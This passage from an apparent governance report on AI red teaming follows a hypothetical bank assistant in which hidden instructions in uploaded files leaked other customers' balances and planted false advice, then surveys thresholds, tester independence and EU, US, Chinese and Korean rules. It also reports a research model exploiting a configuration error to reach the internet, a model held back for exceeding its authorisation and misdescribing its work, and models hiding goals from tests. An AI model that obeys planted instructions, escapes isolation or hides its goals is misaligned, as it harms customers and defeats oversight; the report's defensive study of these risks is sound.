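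NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the US standards agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, gives executive leaders responsibility for such decisions. At the bank, this would probably be the head of retail banking, who wants the assistant and has the authority to do without it. The testers and engineers don't have that authority, so they shouldn't accept the risk on the bank's behalf. The customers whose balances might leak don't sign off on the risk either, so NIST sensibly asks for a written record of the residual risks to users.

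### What the testers covered

A coverage statement lists what a team tested, how deeply, and what it left untested. For the repaired assistant, it might look like this:

| Area | How deeply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers' data, reached through chat or uploaded files | 520 attacks over two weeks, all in English | No leak |
| Search permissions | An engineer read the code and ran the automatic search test | No fault |
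| False advice planted in an uploaded file | About 40 attempts over two days | 3 successes |
| Advice to customers who write poor English | None | Unknown |
| Languages other than English | None | Unknown |
| Attacks that build up over several weeks | None | Unknown |

Testers have little reason to volunteer the last three rows, but governance staff may need them most. Without them, a compliance officer could assume that the team had checked for unfair treatment, as the one at the travel company did.

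NIST asks organisations to document the risks that they "will not – or cannot" measure. The statement should specify which applies. The bank could hire a Welsh-speaking tester next week, but it can't reproduce an attack lasting several weeks in a two-week test.

### Severity and thresholds

The bank's security lead rated the original leak "high". A committee that also weighs card fraud and branch closures needs to know what "high" means for the bank. At the rate the testers observed, a fraudster who uploaded the letter 100 times would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one stranger's balance. The bank might then have to notify a regulator and compensate the customer. Its risk department probably already has a scale for losses of customer data, and the finding should go on that scale.

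The committee should set its thresholds before the test, because people who have seen a result and want to launch tend to find it acceptable. It could follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code define measurable levels of risk in advance and justify which levels they will accept. They also add a safety margin, because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do and attackers may get round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the companies don't proceed until they have reduced it and assessed it again.

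The code's drafters had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and the bank isn't one of them, but it can copy the approach. Suppose it set two limits before the retest: no search may return another customer's account, and planted false advice may succeed in at most one attempt in 100. The assistant met the first limit but not the second. The test also has to be large enough for the limit it checks. For example, 520 attacks without a leak would be too few to support a limit of one leak in a thousand.

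AI developers' risk thresholds are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

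Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. The EU's AI Office said in July 2026 that companies may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and if they provide strict evidence, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

Choosing a threshold is only one of the judgements behind a safety claim. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that companies also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. Governance staff inside a company can ask the testers about them directly. A result is more reassuring if the testers stopped at 520 attacks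 because they were following a statistical plan than if they ran out of money.

### The testers' independence

NIST's standard for independence is fairly easy to meet, since internal experts qualify if they were not front-line developers of the system. Under the EU code's much stricter definition, an "independent external" party has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. A security firm that earns half its income from the bank would meet NIST's standard but probably not the EU code's.

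Outside testers may still face limits on what they can see and publish. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four firms will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from partway through training.

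Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

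These terms seem reasonable for a company with trade secrets, and governance staff could ask for the same right to report a refusal. If a tester can't say that evidence is missing, readers may assume the test found no problems.

### How strong is the evidence?

A report usually contains some claims that someone has tested and others that someone merely believes. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes six grades to help boards tell them apart. Janssen designed them for the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy and treats that work as separate from technical red teaming, but they suit the bank's claims well enough:

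| Grade | Basis for the claim | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Current, traceable and relevant evidence | The developer must give 90 days' notice before retiring the model |
| Tested | A test, pilot, audit or independent review | The search returns only the logged-in customer's records |
| Inferred | Similar cases or expert judgement | Real fraudsters would try attacks like the testers' |
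| Asserted | Too little evidence | The assistant is safe |
| Contradicted | Evidence against it | The output filter stops leaks (it missed 7 of 20) |
| Unknown | Missing or withheld evidence | Customers who write poor English get equally good advice |

In Janssen's scheme, a board shouldn't base a decision on an asserted claim. A contradicted claim should lead to a redesign, a rejection or an explicit acceptance of the risk, and an unknown is itself a finding.

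Janssen also proposes that the board's audit committee, or an equivalent independent committee, commission the work and record its scope in the minutes, so that the executive who wants the project can't narrow it later. Managers could correct factual errors but not soften or delete findings. The red team would present its findings directly to the committee, and management would respond in a separate document.

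The red team may not advise on implementation either. For a technical test, this rule conflicts with the practice Sinha and colleagues describe, in which the host and the red team work together on the remedy. The bank could avoid this conflict by letting one team help with the remedy and hiring another for the retest.

Janssen says that nobody has yet tried the proposed method across organisations or compared it with ordinary audits and risk reviews, and suggests checking whether independent reviewers give the same assumption the same grade. They may not, since a good test report seems to qualify as both "documented" and "tested". Janssen also warns against reading the grades as probabilities and would reserve the full method for major commitments because it takes a lot of resources.

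### A decision note for the bank

The head of retail banking needs about half a page:

> We recommend restricted use of customer assistant 3.3, with account summaries restored on 12 January, customer uploads kept off and earlier uploads deleted from the store. In tests, version 3.2 sometimes showed one customer another customer's balance (BANK-014, severity high). The assistant could search every account, so engineers have limited it to the logged-in customer's records. An outside team then made 520 attacks in English and found no leak. The one known weakness remaining is that an uploaded file can make the assistant give false advice (BANK-019). This happened in 3 of about 40 attempts, above our limit of 1 in 100. The assistant's development lead will repair it by 27 February, and the outside team will retest it by 13 March. Nobody has tested other languages, attacks over several weeks, or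 the advice given to customers who write poor English. The head of customer service will arrange a test of the advice by 30 January. Attackers may still find a route to customer data that the testers missed, and the head of retail banking accepts this residual risk until 31 March. The decision lapses earlier if the assistant gains a new tool, the model changes, or any search returns the wrong customer's account.

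Like the shared record, the note leaves out the details of the attacks, so it can circulate widely.

The note's last sentence resembles a requirement in the EU code for the largest developers. In their reports to the AI Office, they have to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

### How findings enter NIST's four functions

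NIST's 2023 framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The functions have no fixed order, and a single red-team finding can affect all four. NIST is currently revising the framework.

The map function describes what a system is for, who might benefit or be harmed, and how severe the harm could be. It should give an organisation enough information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The bank probably mapped an uploaded letter as a risk only to the customer who uploaded it. After BANK-014, it has to add the risk to other customers.

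The measure function covers the testing, including the coverage statement and the counts. NIST asks organisations to test under conditions similar to those of real use and to check whether the tests themselves work. It also asks them to demonstrate that a system is safe, which a clean red-team result cannot do. It further requires that residual risk stay within the organisation's tolerance, and the committee can decide whether it does.

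The manage function includes deciding whether to proceed and how to respond to each important risk. NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as possible responses. The bank mitigates the leak by limiting the search, avoids the false advice for now by switching off uploads, and accepts that an undiscovered route may remain. Insurance would transfer part of the cost, but not the customer's loss of privacy.

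The govern function sets policies, roles and tolerances for the whole organisation. At this level, the bank could require every assistant to search with the permissions of the person using it. If the bank recorded BANK-014 only as a test result, it might fix this assistant and leave the same fault in one that its mortgage department had built.

### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

NIST wants clear roles but leaves organisations to choose who fills them. Measure 8.1 of the EU code is more specific. It sets out four responsibilities and describes an allocation that the code presumes to be sufficient, provided it suits the model's risks:

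| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the code | Equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as a head of product | The head of retail banking |
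| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | The chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Giving the board or independent body assurance that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | The head of internal audit |

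The rule that the chief risk officer must not also run the product matters most for red teaming. Without it, the executive who wanted the launch could decide how severe the findings were. Under the bank's version, the head of retail banking must get BANK-019 repaired, and the chief risk officer can challenge its severity rating or the repair deadline. Internal audit checks a sample of closed findings to see whether anyone retested them, and the board's committee hears about overdue repairs. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one board member.

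The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 28, 2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. Companies evidently found it hard to interpret. The paper interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, takes account of proportionality, and notes how the measure reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this, the paper derives priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

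The report also covers the next two measures, on resources (including staff, money, information and computing power) and on a healthy risk culture. A chief risk officer who can't see the test logs or pay for a retest will have trouble challenging anyone.

The measure appears to address a gap. In the survey by Stelling and colleagues, the median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit. It was also unclear who had the final say or a veto.

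### Release gates at OpenAI

A release gate is a point that a system can't pass until someone has reviewed the evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes gates between three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated environments. In internal deployment, its employees use them for practical work, and in external deployment they become more broadly available. To advance, a model needs a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

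The evidence governance staff need depends on the model's stage of development. During research, OpenAI can't yet be confident of a model's behaviour, so it relies heavily on isolation. It tests that isolation by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. As a model gains wider access, safety depends more on how the model behaves.

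OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which Stelling and colleagues define as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The argument may be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The bank would make the second kind of argument, that its assistant may obey a hidden instruction but the search can't fetch another customer's records. That argument rests mainly on the code review and the automatic search test. A safety case lets a committee see which conclusion would no longer hold if a particular result turned out to be wrong.

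There is some evidence that release gates can stop a model from being released. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for describing its own work to users. No exercise in the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues had led to such a decision. But OpenAI gave no figures in its statement, so outsiders can't tell what the threshold was or how far the model fell short of it.

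A gate also needs a way to stop work that has already passed it. On September 20, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says a central "Control Room" can now stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

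It is less clear who makes the final decision at each gate. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, company leaders approved or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The November post says only that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations and the board committee may oversee them. A company that copies these gates should also record who can refuse approval at each one.

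### When a court may read the findings

The bank's decision note is evidence for a regulator that the bank tested its assistant and acted on the results, but it is also evidence for a claimant's lawyer that the bank knew about a weakness. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* describes a session at the RSAC 2026 security conference where speakers raised the same tension. David Patariu, an attorney, expected regulators and boards to ask for documentation, and said that scattered tickets and people who think the company does testing would not satisfy them. Kip Boyle, a security consultant, warned that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain the records. A finding that the company chose not to fix could be especially damaging.

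Some companies hope to avoid this through attorney-client privilege, the US rule that protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Boyle said that copying lawyers into emails is not enough. Patariu advises companies to consult lawyers before testing starts, because a company can't successfully claim privilege after its engineers have run the tests, and trying to do so looks like hiding the documents. Even when a claim is valid, US law protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so the bank's engineers could still have to testify that the assistant leaked balances.

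Regulators can demand documents without a lawsuit. On August 29, 2026, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. Some covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations, and companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Companies that sign the EU code also agree to keep track of their key risk decisions so that they can show them to the AI Office.

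Not writing findings down is therefore a poor defence, and it makes repairs harder to track. The bank is better protected if its note records the reason for accepting a risk, the temporary restriction and the repair date, and if the bank then meets that date. If BANK-019 is still open in June with no explanation, the promise to repair it by February will count against the bank. The bank's lawyers can advise on liability in a separate document, and whoever writes the decision note should assume that a judge may read the note.

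## What do regulators need, and what does the law require?

A regulator may ask for the bank's decision note even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas a judge would read it after something had. The regulator may also be reading similar notes from a dozen other banks, with nobody available to explain what the testers meant.

Regulators mainly use such documents to check whether a firm has met a legal duty, to compare firms when deciding which to inspect, and to investigate incidents.

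### What these tasks require

Regulators need a definition of red teaming that stays the same across firms and years, and a coverage statement to check against it. Suppose a rule requires banks to red-team any assistant their customers use. One bank hires an outside team, which makes 520 attacks, while another has an engineer type rude questions for an afternoon. Unless the rule defines red teaming, both banks can say they complied. Industry lists aren't stable enough to supply the definition. If the rule had required banks to test for "LLM03", its meaning would have changed when OWASP reordered its list.

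Comparing firms is harder because they may test with different attacks. A second bank that reports 1 success in 2,000 attempts isn't necessarily safer than the first, which reported 7 in 200. The second bank's testers may have typed their instructions straight into the chat, a method that failed in all 200 attempts at the first bank. Srivastava and colleagues add that an attack success rate applies only to a single session, so an auditor who repeats the test may get a different figure. They suggest running the test several times and using the typical result. For a banking chatbot, they would also report attacks that concern banking separately from those that don't.

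Both suggestions are sensible, but they can't make two banks' rates comparable if the testers had different instructions. A regulator that wants a ranking should probably give every bank the same test. It can use the banks' own reports to see what each bank looked for and whether it fixed the problems it found.

An investigation often starts with a complaint. Suppose a customer writes in March that a stranger knew her balance. The investigator will want to know which version of the assistant was running, whether the bank knew about the leak, and what it had done about it by then. The leaks in testing exposed nobody because the test copy contained only invented customers. But the live service had the same fault, so the investigator would search its logs for the weeks before the repair. If a real balance had reached a stranger, the bank would normally have 72 hours from becoming aware of it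 to notify the authorities under British and EU data-protection law.

Regulators also have to protect what they collect. If an agency held working attacks from every bank, anyone who obtained its files could use them to rob those banks. A bank can instead send the agency only the shared record and let an inspector read the restricted file at the bank's offices.

| What the regulator needs | What the bank could provide |
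|---|---|
| Stable definitions | Its definition of red teaming, and plain descriptions beside any codes |
| Method and coverage | 520 attacks on version 3.3 in two weeks, all in English; no test of advice to customers who write poor English |
| Testers' independence and access | The outside team's name, its other income from the bank, and whether it could read the search code |
| Unresolved findings | BANK-019, false advice from an uploaded file; uploads off; repair due on February 27 |
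| Protected detail | The letter and the full traces, for inspection at the bank |

### EU duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and the systems companies build on them. The strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

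The act defines neither adversarial testing nor red teaming. The European Commission publishes guidelines on the act's rules for AI models, but its *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

Annex XI, which lists the documents developers must keep, mentions red teaming by name. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, developers must describe their evaluation strategies and results, including their criteria, metrics and how they identified limitations. A separate item covers the measures they took for internal or external adversarial testing, giving red teaming as the example. Neither item specifically requires developers to document findings that remain open. Developers don't routinely file these documents, but they must give them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, when it asks.

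The voluntary code of practice is more specific. It lists red teaming as one evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and uplift studies. It also requires signatories to try hard enough to draw out what a model can do. According to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, this means testers must match the abilities of likely misusers, for example by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training, and reduce the chance that the model deceives them.

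Outside evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators may receive access to the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

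Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The report covers the risks, the safeguards and any external evaluations. Companies submit documents through a platform called EU SEND, which the European Commission says protects their confidentiality. Article 78 of the act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

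Very little of this would apply to the bank or cover its leak. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to models, not AI systems. If the developer of the bank's model had signed it, the AI Office might know how well the model resists hidden instructions, but nobody would have told it about a search that could read every customer's account.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

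The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models, including with fines, since August 2, 2026, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

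The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself when the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientists. Before doing so, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, at any level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer who could read the test prompts might work out what the Commission suspected, or train the model on them.

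The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. To judge their independence, it looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria may be hard to meet, since the firms that know most about testing these models tend to work for the companies that make them. Experts also need adequate information security, and a company can object to an expert it thinks fails the criteria.

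In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act. A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to respond. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets redacted, and a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted. Similar access rules might suit disputes over dangerous red-team findings, because the company's outside lawyers and experts could check the evidence without a working attack being widely shared.

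### High-risk systems and banned images

The act's rules for high-risk systems will eventually affect many more companies. They would require developers to test systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and to make them resistant to attacks, but they don't mention red teaming.

The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that they now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Systems built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, have until August 2, 2028.

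The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only explains products and quotes balances. If the bank let it assess whether customers could afford a loan, the rules for stand-alone systems would probably apply. The bank might then count as the system's developer as well as its operator, since it built the assistant around someone else's model.

The Omnibus also added a ban for which red-team evidence could be decisive. Since December 2, 2026, nobody may market in the EU an AI system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

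The restricted file behind a finding is meant to show that a failure is reproducible, so it would give a regulator much stronger evidence than a single screenshot. However, testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children may itself be a crime, as Ofcom warned about British law in 2024.

### The United States

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and notes that the US has no comprehensive federal AI law. The duty to report red-team results to the government ended when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order.

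The US government invites companies to take part in tests of whether their most advanced models can hack. The White House ordered these tests on June 2, 2026 and finalised the framework by early August, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the tests measure offensive ability before wide release, and that officials were still discussing the next steps. Such a test doesn't necessarily show how hard a criminal would have to work to get past a model's safeguards.

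States have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

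Before releasing a new model, these companies also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require outside evaluators or mention red teaming. Companies report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 has a sensible rule on redaction. A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe and justify what it removed, so readers at least know that something is missing.

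New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

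How much Illinois gains from this will depend on what the auditors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At one of the lower levels, auditors might rerun a company's capability tests and confirm that it followed its own criteria for release. This could expose careless work, weak basic security or a company that had reported only its best results. At the third level, the audit's conclusion is very likely to be true, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself. The paper reserves the fourth level for cases where the stakes are as high as in verifying an agreement between the US and China.

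Such audits are still rare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, says an audit should have independent auditors, follow a standard and cover system-level risks. More than two-thirds of the audits it reviewed split the evaluation among several parties, which makes it harder to tell who is accountable for the result. Criteria varied widely, and over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. The review concludes that the audits it covered resemble evaluations more than formal audits. Illinois therefore has until 2028 to find auditors and a standard for them to use, and the ISO/IEC drafts may not be finished by then.

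### China and South Korea

China's rules are the most quantitative. Its national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It developed from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which called for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", so a good score partly measures political conformity.

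Under the 2024 document, people check the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% have to be acceptable. Software checks further samples to the same standard. The company also needs 500 questions that the service should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300, the service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a service that refuses everything.

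Companies can run the tests themselves or hire someone else to do it. Those whose services could influence public opinion file a security assessment with China's cyberspace authorities. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the rules don't mention red teaming but thinks testing thoroughly enough to comply probably involves some form of it.

A fixed set of questions is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming, because testers don't adapt each question to the previous answer. An official can easily check whether a company reached the 90% pass mark, but a service could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. If those failures were all like the bank's leak, customers would be seriously harmed.

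South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act doesn't specify red teaming as the method, so companies have to consult the separate red-teaming guideline the government issued in July. Fines can't exceed 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

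### The rules side by side

Prabhakar and colleagues warn that a binding rule and detailed voluntary guidance can describe the same conduct but create different obligations, so the table marks which schemes are voluntary.

| Rule | Who must test | Is red teaming named or defined? | What companies file | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI | Developers of models with systemic risk | Named as an example; not defined | Documentation on request; serious incidents | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
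| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories, usually with outside evaluators | Named as one method; not defined | Safety framework; Model Report before release | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Developers of those systems | No | Technical documentation for assessment or on request | Authorities and, for some systems, outside assessors |
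| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers assess catastrophic risk | No | Framework, release reports, incidents, internal-use summaries | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, under their published frameworks | No definition of a required red-team test | Framework and incidents | The public for frameworks; the state for incidents |
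| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers, with independent auditors | The added duty is an audit | Framework, incidents and annual audits | The public for frameworks; the state for incidents |
| US federal hacking tests (voluntary) | Companies that agree to take part | No, the tests measure hacking ability | Nothing compulsory | The federal government |
| China's security standard | Companies offering generative AI to the public | No, it uses question banks | Security assessment, for services that could influence opinion | Cyberspace authorities |
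| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above the training threshold | Not in the act; a separate guideline covers it | Results of risk management | Science ministry |

None of these rules requires a developer to give its full test results to the companies that operate the model. The bank would learn only what the developer published or what their contract required the developer to share.

### The audit gap

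A regulator that receives one of these filings also needs to be able to check it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nobody outside the company can check claims about the gravest risks. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed for the evidence a rule requires and the access independent evaluators have.

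They examined 21 instruments. Seventeen were laws, codes and guidelines issued after 2019 in 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, were the OECD's 2019 recommendation, a UN resolution, companies' own safety frameworks and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Seth and Sankarapu judged how much access to a model each instrument's evidence would require, using five levels: sending prompts and reading replies, reading documents, seeing some of the model's internal activity, having the full weights and training data, and access backed by state power. They compared this with the access that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They coded an instrument green if evaluators had enough access, amber if a special arrangement could provide it, and red if the necessary access wasn't in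 use at scale.

No instrument was fully green. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit came closest, because tests can support most of its claims, such as that bias stays within a stated limit. In the full table, 16 instruments are amber, three are red (SB 53, SB 1047 and the AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems), and the UN resolution has no colour.

The coding rests on the argument that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it has no hidden goal. A model that hides a goal throughout the test produces the same record as one that never had it. Kaur calculated a similar limit.

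Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what red teaming can establish, and evaluators to look inside models as well. They cite an experiment in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detected 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

In the pilot they propose, a company would make a checkable claim, such as that its model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that alters the model's internal activity to see whether refusals drop. An outside verifier would repeat all three in a sealed computing environment to keep the weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed. They think probes and smaller experiments are feasible now for models with up to 70 billion parameters,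 but that the full set isn't yet feasible for the largest models.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one kind of weak evidence with another, since a company might train a model to produce good probe results. They answer that three different kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask companies to prove less.

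The coding is less convincing than the proposal. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. They describe the evidence under the EU code as purely behavioural, although the code's examples of access include activations and gradients, which belong two levels higher on their scale. They also say that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation under it.

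SB 53 and Article 55 have the same entry for access, prompts and documents, but SB 53 is rated red and Article 55 amber. The difference seems to come from the claims that Seth and Sankarapu read into SB 53, such as the absence of hidden objectives. The act requires companies to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, which is much less than proving that a model has no secret goals. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding depends partly on judgement, and report that changing the five most debatable amber ratings would not remove the gap.

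The gap has also narrowed somewhat since they published in May. The Commission's July regulation lets its evaluators demand far more access than companies usually grant by agreement, and Illinois has restored some of the outside scrutiny that California dropped after SB 1047. But even an official who has a model's weights still has no reliable way to find a hidden goal in the model.

The bank's leak is much easier to check. An inspector can log in as one invented customer, search for another's account and see what the system returns, without needing a theory of the model's goals.

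### Is red teaming precise enough to be a legal duty?

Eichen argues for making red teaming compulsory because any other kind of rule is hard to write. What counts as a harmful output depends on the setting, and a small change in the prompt can change the reply, so a fixed numerical standard will miss a lot. A regulator could instead list the outcomes it most wants to prevent and require independent testers to look for them. Eichen points out that regulators already use independent tests and audits where statistics can't capture everything, as in health care and autonomous vehicles. But testers would need accreditation, and regulators would have to agree on good practice.

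Companies decide how much of a voluntary red teaming exercise to publish, and those with the worst findings have the most reason to publish little. A regulator with legal powers can ask for what they leave out.

Ofcom was more cautious. In 2024, it thought red teaming had significant potential, partly because testers can adapt an exercise to its setting and update their attacks as users' behaviour changes. It didn't recommend red teaming in its formal codes, but said it might do so later. Britain's Online Safety Act already requires the services it covers to assess the risks from their generative AI features.

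Ofcom's main reason was that nobody agreed on how to do red teaming, what skills it required or what it should achieve. Without industry standards, testers couldn't know whether their work was good. Because each team tailors its attacks to the system, Ofcom couldn't easily compare firms' results. It also wanted to know more about the costs and the effects on users' privacy and freedom of expression. The concern about expression is reasonable, since a firm that had to report few harmful answers could do so by refusing lawful questions. China's limit on unnecessary refusals addresses that problem, although the Chinese state also decides which questions should be answered.

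The flexibility Ofcom likes therefore also makes the duty hard to enforce. If the law accepts any adversarial test, it encourages the security theatre that Feffer and colleagues describe. If it sets a number of prompts and a pass mark, firms will write prompts that help them pass. OWASP's manual and South Korea's guideline, both published after Ofcom's paper, give firms more help in deciding what to do, but inspectors still have no agreed minimum to check against.

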